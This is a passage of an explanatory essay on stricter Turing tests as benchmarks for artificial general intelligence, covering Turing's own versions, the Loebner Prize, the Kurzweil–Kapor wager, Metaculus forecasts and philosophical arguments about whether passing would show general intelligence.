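# Stricter Turing tests as benchmarks for artificial general intelligence

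## Turing's test and what makes a version weak or strict

The Turing test is a way of judging machine intelligence by conversation. In its best-known form, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if people cannot do so reliably. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game", and no program came near to passing it until large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were developed decades later. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran games of five and fifteen minutes with students and paid online volunteers as interrogators, and found that three language models could pass when prompted to play a suitable character. They added that the result raises questions about how well the test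 measures intelligence.

Some researchers would now retire the test. Others want to make it harder, with hours of questioning, expert interrogators or difficult tasks, and to treat a pass as a milestone for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. These harder versions may be better markers of general intelligence than the usual short test, or they may only test more strictly whether a machine resembles a person. Turing's original proposal matters a good deal here, because his account of the game lacks several features of the short test.

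### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and set out to replace it. He began with a party game played without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator puts typed questions to both, then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing.

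A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the one between the man and the woman. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection containing Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing meant this, because Turing later gave the woman's part to a man and on the radio described the machine as pretending to be a man.

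On Copeland's reading, the all-human game sets the pass mark. If interrogators get the man and the woman the wrong way round in 40% of games, the machine passes if they also go wrong in at least 40% of its games. Gullible interrogators will make many mistakes in both, so the comparison partly corrects for a poor panel, which a fixed percentage cannot do. However, the mark also drops if the men happen to be bad at passing for women, which has nothing to do with computers. Not everyone accepts Copeland's reading, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the man-and-woman game a "red herring".

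Turing put few limits on the questioning. He thought it could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples are writing a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, adding two numbers and choosing a chess move. The imagined witness (Turing's word for whoever is answering) declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, then finds the checkmate. The original game therefore includes hard tasks, although a witness may decline one, as many people would.

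The figures that people usually associate with the test come from a forecast in another part of the paper, before Turing answers objections. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not write that a machine that meets those figures thinks.

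Later writers have nevertheless used the forecast as a rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among three ways of scoring the game, alongside Turing's comparison with the man-and-woman game and a rule that the machine must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator. A program that interrogators mistake for the human in 35% of games passes under the forecast, since the interrogators are right only 65% of the time, but fails under the chance rule, which requires more than 50%. Under Turing's comparison, the result also depends on how often interrogators are wrong in the man-and-woman game.

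### The radio version of 1952

Turing described the test again in a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, preserved as a typescript in the Turing Digital Archive (*Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, 1952). *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) quotes the main rules. A jury questions a single hidden witness, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jurors, "who should not be expert about machines". Each jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so its members cannot play safe by always answering "machine". This is a two-party test, with one interrogator or panel and one witness, whereas the 1950 game is a three-party test because the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side.

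Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studied the radio scripts, describes more of the rules in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The jurors may ask "anything" and need not phrase their remarks as questions. The machine may use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. Turing also said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Two years earlier, he had predicted that a machine would reach the five-minute, 70% level in only fifty years. He was probably dating two different achievements, with the five-minute figure marking a point well short of a full pass, though he may instead have grown more cautious.

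### Was the original weak?

Turing's original test was strict in its duration and subject matter. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he did not require a time limit on the game itself, so interrogators could continue until they felt sure. He also did not fix the number of games.

Turing's use of non-specialist interrogators made his test more lenient, and he seems to have intended this. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) grants that a non-specialist makes the game somewhat easier for the machine, and explains the choice as a half-serious challenge to critics who were confident of human superiority. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds a further motive in Turing's 1948 report, which observed that someone who has worked out the rules of a machine's behaviour feels little temptation to see intelligence in it. If so, an expert may fail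 to recognise an intelligent machine, just as a novice may make the opposite mistake. Gonçalves also thinks that Turing wanted ordinary interrogators because a pass would then reflect a change in how the public sees machines.

Kabbach instead reads the "average interrogator" of 1950 as a statistical average over many people's verdicts. That reading would allow some shrewd people on the panel, but the 1952 wording still excludes specialists in machines. A strict test can therefore remove the time limit and still follow Turing, but using AI researchers as interrogators departs from him. That departure may be an improvement, but it needs a defence that doesn't rely on the 1950 paper.

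There is also a case for treating the five-minute version as the real test. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that it is the least underspecified of several versions in Turing's paper and the one Turing tied most directly to a future trial. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". But that experiment would check Turing's forecast, which could come true even if interrogators still did much better against the machine than against the man.

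Gonçalves draws a more radical conclusion from the shifting versions. He considers the game a thought experiment that Turing varied to suit each argument, and he holds that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player, so nobody has ever run a real Turing test. He cites Turing's remark that it would be cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand. But a ban on preparation is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, where Turing imagines a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and even harder to reconcile with the tricks he allowed in 1952. The question still matters because the passes that Jones and Bergen report relied mostly on a persona prompt, a set of instructions telling the model what sort of person to imitate.

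### The weak form in practice

The longest-running attempt to stage the test was the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that the businessman Hugh Loebner founded and that ran from 1991 to 2019. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) summarises its rules. The best program of the year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program that fooled half the judges in a three-party game would have won a silver medal and $25,000, and one that passed a version requiring a robot body would have won a gold medal and $100,000. No program won silver or gold. Games ran from 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year. At the first contest, according to an essay on the website Gigamonkeys, ten judges spent fourteen minutes at each terminal. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues played both of Turing's games without a time limit.

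The early contests also restricted the topic of conversation. The organisers had lifted that restriction by the late 1990s, as *Human-Computer Conversation* records, but they still regulated typing speed so that fast answers would not reveal the programs. The 1998 winner's persona was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

The contest drew harsh criticism from the start. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome and that the technology was not ready for it. In 1995, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize", as Gonçalves recounts. Even the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

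The bronze medal caused much of the trouble because some program had to win it every year, however poor the field. The easiest way to win was to seem slightly less mechanical than the other entrants, which rewarded canned jokes and evasions over any attempt at understanding. The rule for silver was more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, entrants came nowhere near Turing's standard by the end of the century.

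In 2014, many newspapers reported that a chatbot had passed the Turing test for the first time, at an event held at the Royal Society on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. The chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges that it was human. According to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), the organisers allowed five minutes for each conversation, did not restrict the subject, and counted it a pass if at least 30% of the judges took the program for a human. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* also describes the event as the first time a machine passed.

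Temtsin and colleagues reject it, as does Proudfoot. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and the organisers turned this forecast about progress into a pass mark of fooling them at least 30% of the time. The same score would have been a clear failure under the Loebner rule for silver. Temtsin and colleagues also suspect that the judges made allowances for a machine posing as a foreign child. This objection is weaker in Turing's own terms because, as Proudfoot observes, the tricks he allowed would include posing as a foreigner to dodge awkward questions. But it does show how much a lenient judge and a short conversation can conceal, since an interrogator can learn very little in five minutes from a boy who is excused from knowing things.

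### The settings an organiser can tighten

The name "Turing test" thus covers procedures of very different difficulty. Seven settings account for most of the variation.

| Setting | Looser | Tighter | In Turing's texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Two to five minutes | Hours, or no limit | No limit on the game; five minutes in the forecast |
| Witnesses | One at a time | Human and machine side by side | Two in 1950, one in 1952 |
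| Interrogators | Members of the public | Experts in AI or in the subject of the questions | "Average"; not expert about machines |
| Incentives | Flat fee | Bonus for a correct verdict | None mentioned |
| Tasks and media | Small talk by text | Hard problems, voice, video, online tools | Almost any subject, by teleprinter |
| Pass rule | Fool 30% of judges | Reach 50%, or match an all-human game | Match the man-and-woman game |
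| Number of trials | A handful | Enough to rule out luck | Several interrogators, with statistics |

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) suggests a stricter test with longer conversations, domain experts as evaluators, audio and video, and real tasks such as placing an online order or building a website. Both witnesses might be able to use the internet and other AI systems, and the human witness might be, for example, an expert programmer.

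Duration matters mainly because it limits the number of questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. Temtsin and colleagues point out that a chatbot can use up a fixed period by writing long replies. They also note that a three-party game splits the interrogator's time between two witnesses, so adding a second witness without extending the game makes the test stricter in one respect but weaker in another.

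Jones and Bergen still see two advantages in having a second witness. The interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person instead of an imagined one, and cannot call everyone human, because exactly one of the pair is known to be a machine. The drawback is that the result also depends on the human witness. A bored or careless person gives dull answers, which lets the machine win with mediocre ones. To address this, Rahimov and colleagues paid the interrogator and the human witness a 50-cent fee each, plus a 50-cent bonus each whenever the interrogator identified the machine correctly. They also screened out inattentive players with a short quiz on the instructions.

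Only the rate over many games is informative, not the result of a single game. As the computer scientist Stuart Shieber remarked in a later work that Kabbach quotes, the interrogator would have to name one of the witnesses as the machine even if both were human.

More time, better incentives and more games all help to answer more reliably Turing's question of whether interrogators can tell the two witnesses apart. Changing the tasks can add a different question. If witnesses must build a working website, the test also measures whether the machine can do the work, and a witness can no longer decline, as Turing's did when asked for a sonnet, by saying it is not their sort of thing. Proposals differ in which settings they change. The wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, for instance, relies on hours of interviews.

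### What a benchmark for AGI has to do

AGI has no settled definition. Some people define it by jobs, as a system that outdoes humans at most economically valuable work. Others define it by a list of mental abilities, as a system that matches an ordinary or a well-educated adult on each. The wording can matter commercially. Temtsin and colleagues cite the $13 billion contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, and write that the two companies have yet to agree on what the term means. Both definitions describe a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, and a system could meet either one without seeming human.

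An operational benchmark replaces a disputed word with a procedure. Its rules must be definite enough that strangers could run it and agree on the result. The Goostman event did not meet this standard, because people disputed the pass mark afterwards. The result must also show whether a system has the property being tested for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction when it discusses Turing's forecast. Whether computers can reach the five-minute, 70% level is an empirical question, and whether reaching it would show thought or intelligence is a conceptual one. Careful rules can settle the empirical question without answering the conceptual one.

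A benchmark for AGI can give a false pass, when a machine without general intelligence passes, or a false fail, when a machine with general intelligence fails. The classic example of a false pass is a hypothetical machine that the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described in 1956. It looks up a stored reply to everything an interrogator could say. For a game of fixed length, the table of replies is finite, so in principle the machine could pass without thinking. Copeland answers that no such table could exist in the actual world, and that Turing needed his test to work only there. This answer is stronger for longer games. With *k* possible messages at each turn and *n* turns, the table needs on the order of *kⁿ* entries, so each extra turn multiplies its size by *k*.

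Turing himself raised the possibility of a false fail. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that any interrogator would spot it. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine played the game well. His reply is adequate for his purpose, since he wanted to show that a thinking machine was possible, and one clear pass would do that. It is much less adequate for people who want to use the test to determine when AGI has arrived. If the test produced many false fails, they would recognize AGI late, perhaps by years, and some of the changes that guard against false passes could make the delay longer. An interrogator who knows every mannerism of current language models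 will correctly fail more machines that lack general intelligence, but will also fail a fully capable machine that shares those mannerisms.

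## The written rules of the stricter tests, and what forecasters expect

People who bet on a Turing test have to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, so some of the fullest rules for a stricter test come from a wager and from questions on forecasting websites. In these rules, the interrogators are called judges.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

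One trial needs three judges, three human witnesses and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by instant message for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. By comparison, Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes.

All the candidates are supposed to respond in as human a way as possible, and they may invent their life histories. The judges should not know the human witnesses personally or by reputation. No judge or human witness may have their intelligence enhanced by machine intelligence, including by external computers, so it seems a judge could not ask another AI to analyse a suspicious answer.

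The computer must pass in two ways. Each judge first labels every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three human witnesses. An invented set of rankings shows how this works:

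| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Witness A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Witness B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Witness C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The computer ties with B and beats C, so it passes the ranking part even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four. The ranking protects against generous judges. If they labelled all four candidates human, the computer would pass the first part, but it would still fail the test if they consistently ranked it last. The labels protect against overly suspicious judges, who might mistake two of the human witnesses for machines. A computer could outrank those two and still fail because the judges had labelled it a machine too.

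Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how to combine the trials in a session, so it is unclear whether a computer that passes one trial out of three has passed the test. Its chance of passing by luck depends heavily on the answer. They also did not require the judges to have any expertise. They left the choice of judges to a committee of three people, one representing Kurzweil, one representing Kapor and one holding a "middle ground" position. The committee also writes the detailed instructions, and if either man is unavailable, it can amend the general rules when it finds them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. The wager is strict about time, but its strictness about judges depends on the committee, whose members may not have been chosen yet.

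### Why the two men disagreed

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer lacks a body, senses, feelings and awareness, and so cannot have the experiences that people talk about all the time. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission exam, because he thought the exam relied on retained facts, but not one surviving questions about being human from a "smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge from scanned books, among other sources, but Kapor thought that most knowledge of physical and emotional life was tacit, so people never write it down and a machine cannot read it.

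In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called this the most compelling of Kapor's points. He replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction over the web. They would have real or virtual bodies, and engineers would learn how emotion works by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that because the Turing test measures performance, a machine would not need consciousness to pass, only the abilities that go with self-awareness, such as building a model of itself.

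Neither man described the route AI took. Language models learn largely from written text, the method Kapor expected to fail, and they have passed the short test without anyone first reverse-engineering the brain. Writing evidently contains enough about human life for a machine to pass a fifteen-minute test with a lay interrogator. Kapor's argument could still hold for a two-hour test with a judge who knows what to look for.

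Kurzweil also conceded that a machine taking the test has to defend a fictional life history, which is harder than defending a real one, even for a person. He concluded that an AI would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass. If he is right, passing the wager's test requires more than AGI, and some of the extra difficulty comes from keeping up a lie.

### Conversation joined to other tasks

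Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. A question "resolves" when the site's administrators settle the outcome. In two of its best-known questions, users predict when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system and when someone will announce a "general" one. Both questions include a Turing test among several requirements.

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a single system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

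- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by understanding the situation;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

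An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, reconstructs the contest's final from archived pages. Four judges, four programs and four humans took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. The essay calls this test the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it, which a written exam cannot do.

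When the question was a year old, it still referred to the "first AGI", and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a forecast of 2036. According to the post, the four tasks were easier than full human-level intelligence, but a system would need some impressive general ability to succeed in such different areas. The "first AGI" label was later changed to "weakly general".

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has harder requirements. Only "at least some humans" need be able to meet each one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market on the same question, reproduces the criteria:

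- The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges' instructions are to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
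- It must average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and score at least 75% in every subject.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

The last three tasks cover abilities that a conversation tests badly or not at all. A judge who exchanges messages with a machine cannot find out whether it can fit small parts together. Even intellectual ability is hard to judge in an imitation game, because showing too much of it can make a machine seem less human. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, remarked that an exact figure for the population of Norway would not strike him as very humanlike. A contestant would do better to answer "No idea", even though that would not help anyone who wanted to know the figure.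 On an exam or a programming problem, pretending to be ignorant does not help the machine.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the parts of the car while working on it. This condition rules out using a separate specialised program for each of the four tasks. A single system would have to pass as an ordinary person in one part of the test and, in another, answer questions across more subjects than almost any person has mastered. Passing both parts is better evidence of generality than passing the interview alone.

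All of the tasks are short, so a system could complete every one and still be unable to manage a project that lasts for weeks or produce a new scientific idea. Conversely, a system that could do all office work but lacked good robotics would fail the model car task, even though some definitions of AGI would count it.

The rules for settling the question are also looser than the criteria suggest. The machine must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed. The question can also resolve without any demonstration, through either a confident and credible statement by the system's developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The reported date of "general AI" could therefore come before any judge has interviewed the system.

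### The long, informed, adversarial test

The Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) drops the extra tasks and makes the conversation harder. Its author, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, thought it defined AGI more clearly and thoroughly than an earlier question. He defined each adjective in the title.

A test is "long" if the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. Read literally, this allows four judges to share the two hours, whereas each judge in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager gets two hours with each candidate. A test is "informed" if every judge and every human witness has an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. It is "adversarial" if the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human witnesses try in good faith to show that they are human. The test can use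 any medium that allows natural language.

Most versions of the test only require the human witness to behave like a person, but Barnett's requires expert witnesses, who know what current systems do badly and can choose to show that they do it well. The witnesses and judges are in effect one team, which loses if the machine passes. This removes most of the advantage a machine gains from a bored or careless human witness.

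Barnett's pass mark is fairly lenient. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, half the judges need to rate it as more human than just one of them. Barnett noted that this would happen if half the judges named a human as their single best guess for the impostor. The machine could therefore pass even if the other half correctly picked it, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing among the six candidates.

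With only one human witness, the same rule becomes the familiar 50% win rate, so the test's difficulty depends on the number of witnesses, which Barnett left open. The wager's ranking rule is stricter. If every judge ranked the machine above the same human witness and below the other two, the machine would meet Barnett's threshold but fail the wager.

A fifth specification comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament asked about a unified system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours. These criteria resemble those for general AI, with the Atari game in place of the model car. Hadshar considers them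 harder than the weakly general criteria and easier than the general ones.

| Test | Duration | Judges | Human witnesses | Other tasks | Pass rule for the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Two hours per interview, 24 per trial | Three, with no expertise required | Three, unknown to the judges | None | Two of three judges label it human, and its median rank matches or beats two human witnesses |
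| Weakly general AI | 25 minutes per round, on the Loebner model | Four | Four, one per round | Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, Atari game | Fool half the judges |
| General AI | Two hours | Number open; instructed to unmask the machine | Number open | Model car, exam questions, programming | "Reliably pass", on the strength of one well-designed test |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least two consecutive hours | AI experts, number open | AI experts, number open | None | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of human witnesses |
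| Tournament question | Two hours | Number open | Number open | Exam questions, programming, Atari game | "Reliably pass" |

No test in the table is the strictest in every respect. The wager has the most questioning and the tougher ranking rule, but its judges could be laypeople. Barnett's test has the best-prepared humans but a low pass mark. The general-AI question requires the widest range of abilities but leaves most of the interview's design to the organiser.

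### Has anyone run them?

Nobody appears to have run any of the two-hour tests in full. The last Loebner contest, in 2019, dropped its judges, so an organiser would have to recreate the older final to resolve the weakly general question. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), another Metaculus question that depended on the contest, opened in September 2021. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" a month later, probably because no contest remained to award the medal.

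The Long Now Foundation administers the wager, but the rules create little incentive to hold a session early. Kurzweil or a committee member may call one before 2029 only if they find the money for it, and the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final session.

Weaker tests have not settled the bet. In 2014, organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in agreeing, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

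### The forecasts

The two Metaculus questions about general AI have the most recent figures. The first date in each cell is the median, which means the community thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after it. The dates in brackets mark the start and end of the middle half of the forecast.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | No figure available |
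| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| After 10 November 2026 | No figure available | 15 April 2030 |

The October 2025 figure for weakly general AI comes from Anthony's question page. The two fuller sets from 2026 come from Metaculus, one from June and the other from some weeks or months later. Neither question had resolved as of its latest listing. The median for general AI was 2040 in October 2022. It moved almost three years closer between June 2026 and the latest listing, with over two years of that shift occurring by October.

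The weakly general forecast, by contrast, was already 2028 in October 2022 and has hardly moved since, despite four years of rapid progress in AI, possibly because progress does not remove the practical obstacles. Somebody must organise a Loebner-style test, and somebody must build a system to pretend to be human. AI companies would also have to show that their training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. A developer's statement can resolve the harder question, so its forecast may follow AI capability more closely.

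The latest available forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test dates from October 2025. The median of 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 9 November 2026 to October 2033. The November 2026 date has gone by, apparently without a pass. Barnett (2020) also asked about the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025 the community of 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%, and Metaculus gave the same figure in November. Since the long test's median fell in 2029, its forecasters must have put the chance of a pass before 2030 at only a little over half. One would expect this lower probability if expert judges and witnesses make the task harder, though the two groups of forecasters were not the same.

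Bettors on Manifold were less confident about the wager. In late 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on whether an AI would pass the wager's test, at 52% and 55%. The thirty-point difference under the same written rules shows how much a forecast depends on who makes it and how the site rewards forecasters. It may also reflect different guesses about whether the test will take place.

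Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much later dates. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts, who debated the questions in teams over four months. Only some of them answered each question. The superforecasters' median date for a system that met the tournament's four criteria was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097, and the nine AI specialists among them had the same median. At the time, Metaculus users expected a system to meet the harder general-AI criteria by 2040.

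Either the superforecasters were far too cautious or Metaculus is now far too optimistic. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants did not update their forecasts afterwards, so the newer Metaculus figures draw on much better information. But some tournament teams argued that Metaculus leans towards optimism about AI, and the site may attract people who are unusually interested in the subject.

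### What the forecasts can show

A forecast of this kind can at best estimate when someone will meet a written standard and indicate which standards people consider harder. It cannot establish that meeting the standard would mean general intelligence has arrived, no matter how many people contribute to the forecast.

Critics suspect that many Metaculus users read "general AI" in the title and forecast their own idea of AGI, with little attention to the criteria. The history of the weakly general question gives this some support. When *On the Loebner Silver Prize* appeared, the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The paper described this as hard to imagine because the chatbots of the day were so far from surviving a Loebner final. July 2024 passed and the question stayed open. An event with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out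 of four, so one miss proves little, but the forecast is easier to understand if people were thinking about AI progress in general rather than a test with four judges who have 25 minutes each.

The tournament allows a more direct check, because its organisers later surveyed the participants about AGI under a separate definition. Hadshar reports that the survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, but their median date for a system that met the four criteria, including the two-hour adversarial test, was 2060. The two answers imply a chance of more than a third that a system meets the criteria by 2060 and that AGI, as the survey defined it, has still not arrived by 2070. The experts' answers followed the same pattern, with a median of 2046 for the criteria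 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2070.

These participants evidently distinguished the written test from AGI and thought the test much easier. The comparison is rough, since the survey offered no reward for accuracy and more people answered it than had answered the original question. Some of the answers also conflict. About 26% of the superforecasters rated AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072.

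Metaculus users have made a similar distinction between conversation and work. In October 2025, they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030. At the time, a smaller group of 65 gave a 13% chance that an AI would by then have turned $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, acting on a single instruction. Very few people could do that either, so the lower figure partly reflects a much harder task. But it also suggests that forecasters can expect an AI to pass 24 hours of interviews and still doubt that it could run a successful business.

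## Would passing a strict test show general intelligence?

An old argument holds that only a generally intelligent machine could pass an unrestricted interview, because the interrogator may raise any subject and a machine with a narrow skill will sooner or later meet a question outside it. This implies that some forecasters are wrong to expect a machine to pass hours of interviews before it can do most human work. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies an early form of the argument in Descartes. He thought a machine might match or beat people at particular tasks but would fail at others, because it lacked reason, the "universal instrument" that serves in every situation.

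Dennett gave the best-known modern defence in his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?". *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarised the essay for an early AI mailing list. Dennett argued that Turing meant the test as a "conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy even a stern sceptic, and not as a tool for scientific psychology. He compared it to a quick test for great cities, in which a city counts as great if a visitor can do a few demanding things there on a randomly chosen day, such as hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt. A city that has these few things will almost certainly have much else that the visitor did not check, even though owning a Rembrandt is not what makes a city great.

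A system could pass a strict test without general intelligence if its developers knew the tasks beforehand and prepared it for them. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum essay, cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to score well on it, and predicts that the first system to pass will probably lack the intelligence the test is meant to detect. This worry applies with some force to language models, because developers train them to continue text as a person would, which is close to what the test rewards.

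The natural reply is that free questioning has no fixed list of questions to prepare for. Dennett called the unrestricted test, as Turing conceived it, "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", and added, "I defy anyone to improve upon it." But he warned that weakened versions were everywhere. In the summary to a reprint, *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), he wrote that people typically "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude" and that a computer was unlikely ever to pass it.

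Language models have since passed the short test, so a defender of Dennett's argument must either accept that these models think or say that the short test is one of the weakened versions. The second answer is reasonable, but credible only from someone who says in advance which version would count, as Kurzweil and Kapor did.

### When organisers restrict the questions

The first Loebner contest, in 1991, was a "cheapened" Turing test in Dennett's sense. Shieber, one of the referees, wrote in his 1994 critique that the contest added two rules. Each conversation had to keep to one announced topic, and the judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", which five of the ten judges classed as human. Shieber puts the conversations at about seven minutes each, half the length given in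 the Gigamonkeys essay.

Weintraub's program repeated the judges' phrases back to them and often made no sense. Since a whimsical speaker might do the same, hardly any reply could count as evidence that it was a program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would identify his own program as a computer. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule against trickery, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule.

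Shieber concluded that under restrictions of this kind, we can no longer infer intelligence from a pass. Turing had chosen conversation because it is open-ended, and the organisers could not say clearly what their restrictions excluded. The referees spent some time discussing what a judge might naturally ask about Washington, DC. A question about zoos seemed fine, but "Are there any dogs in Washington?" seemed an odd thing to ask a stranger on a plane. One referee would have disallowed a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo as off topic.

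### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect performance on a test where interrogators may ask anything would not be enough to show intelligence.

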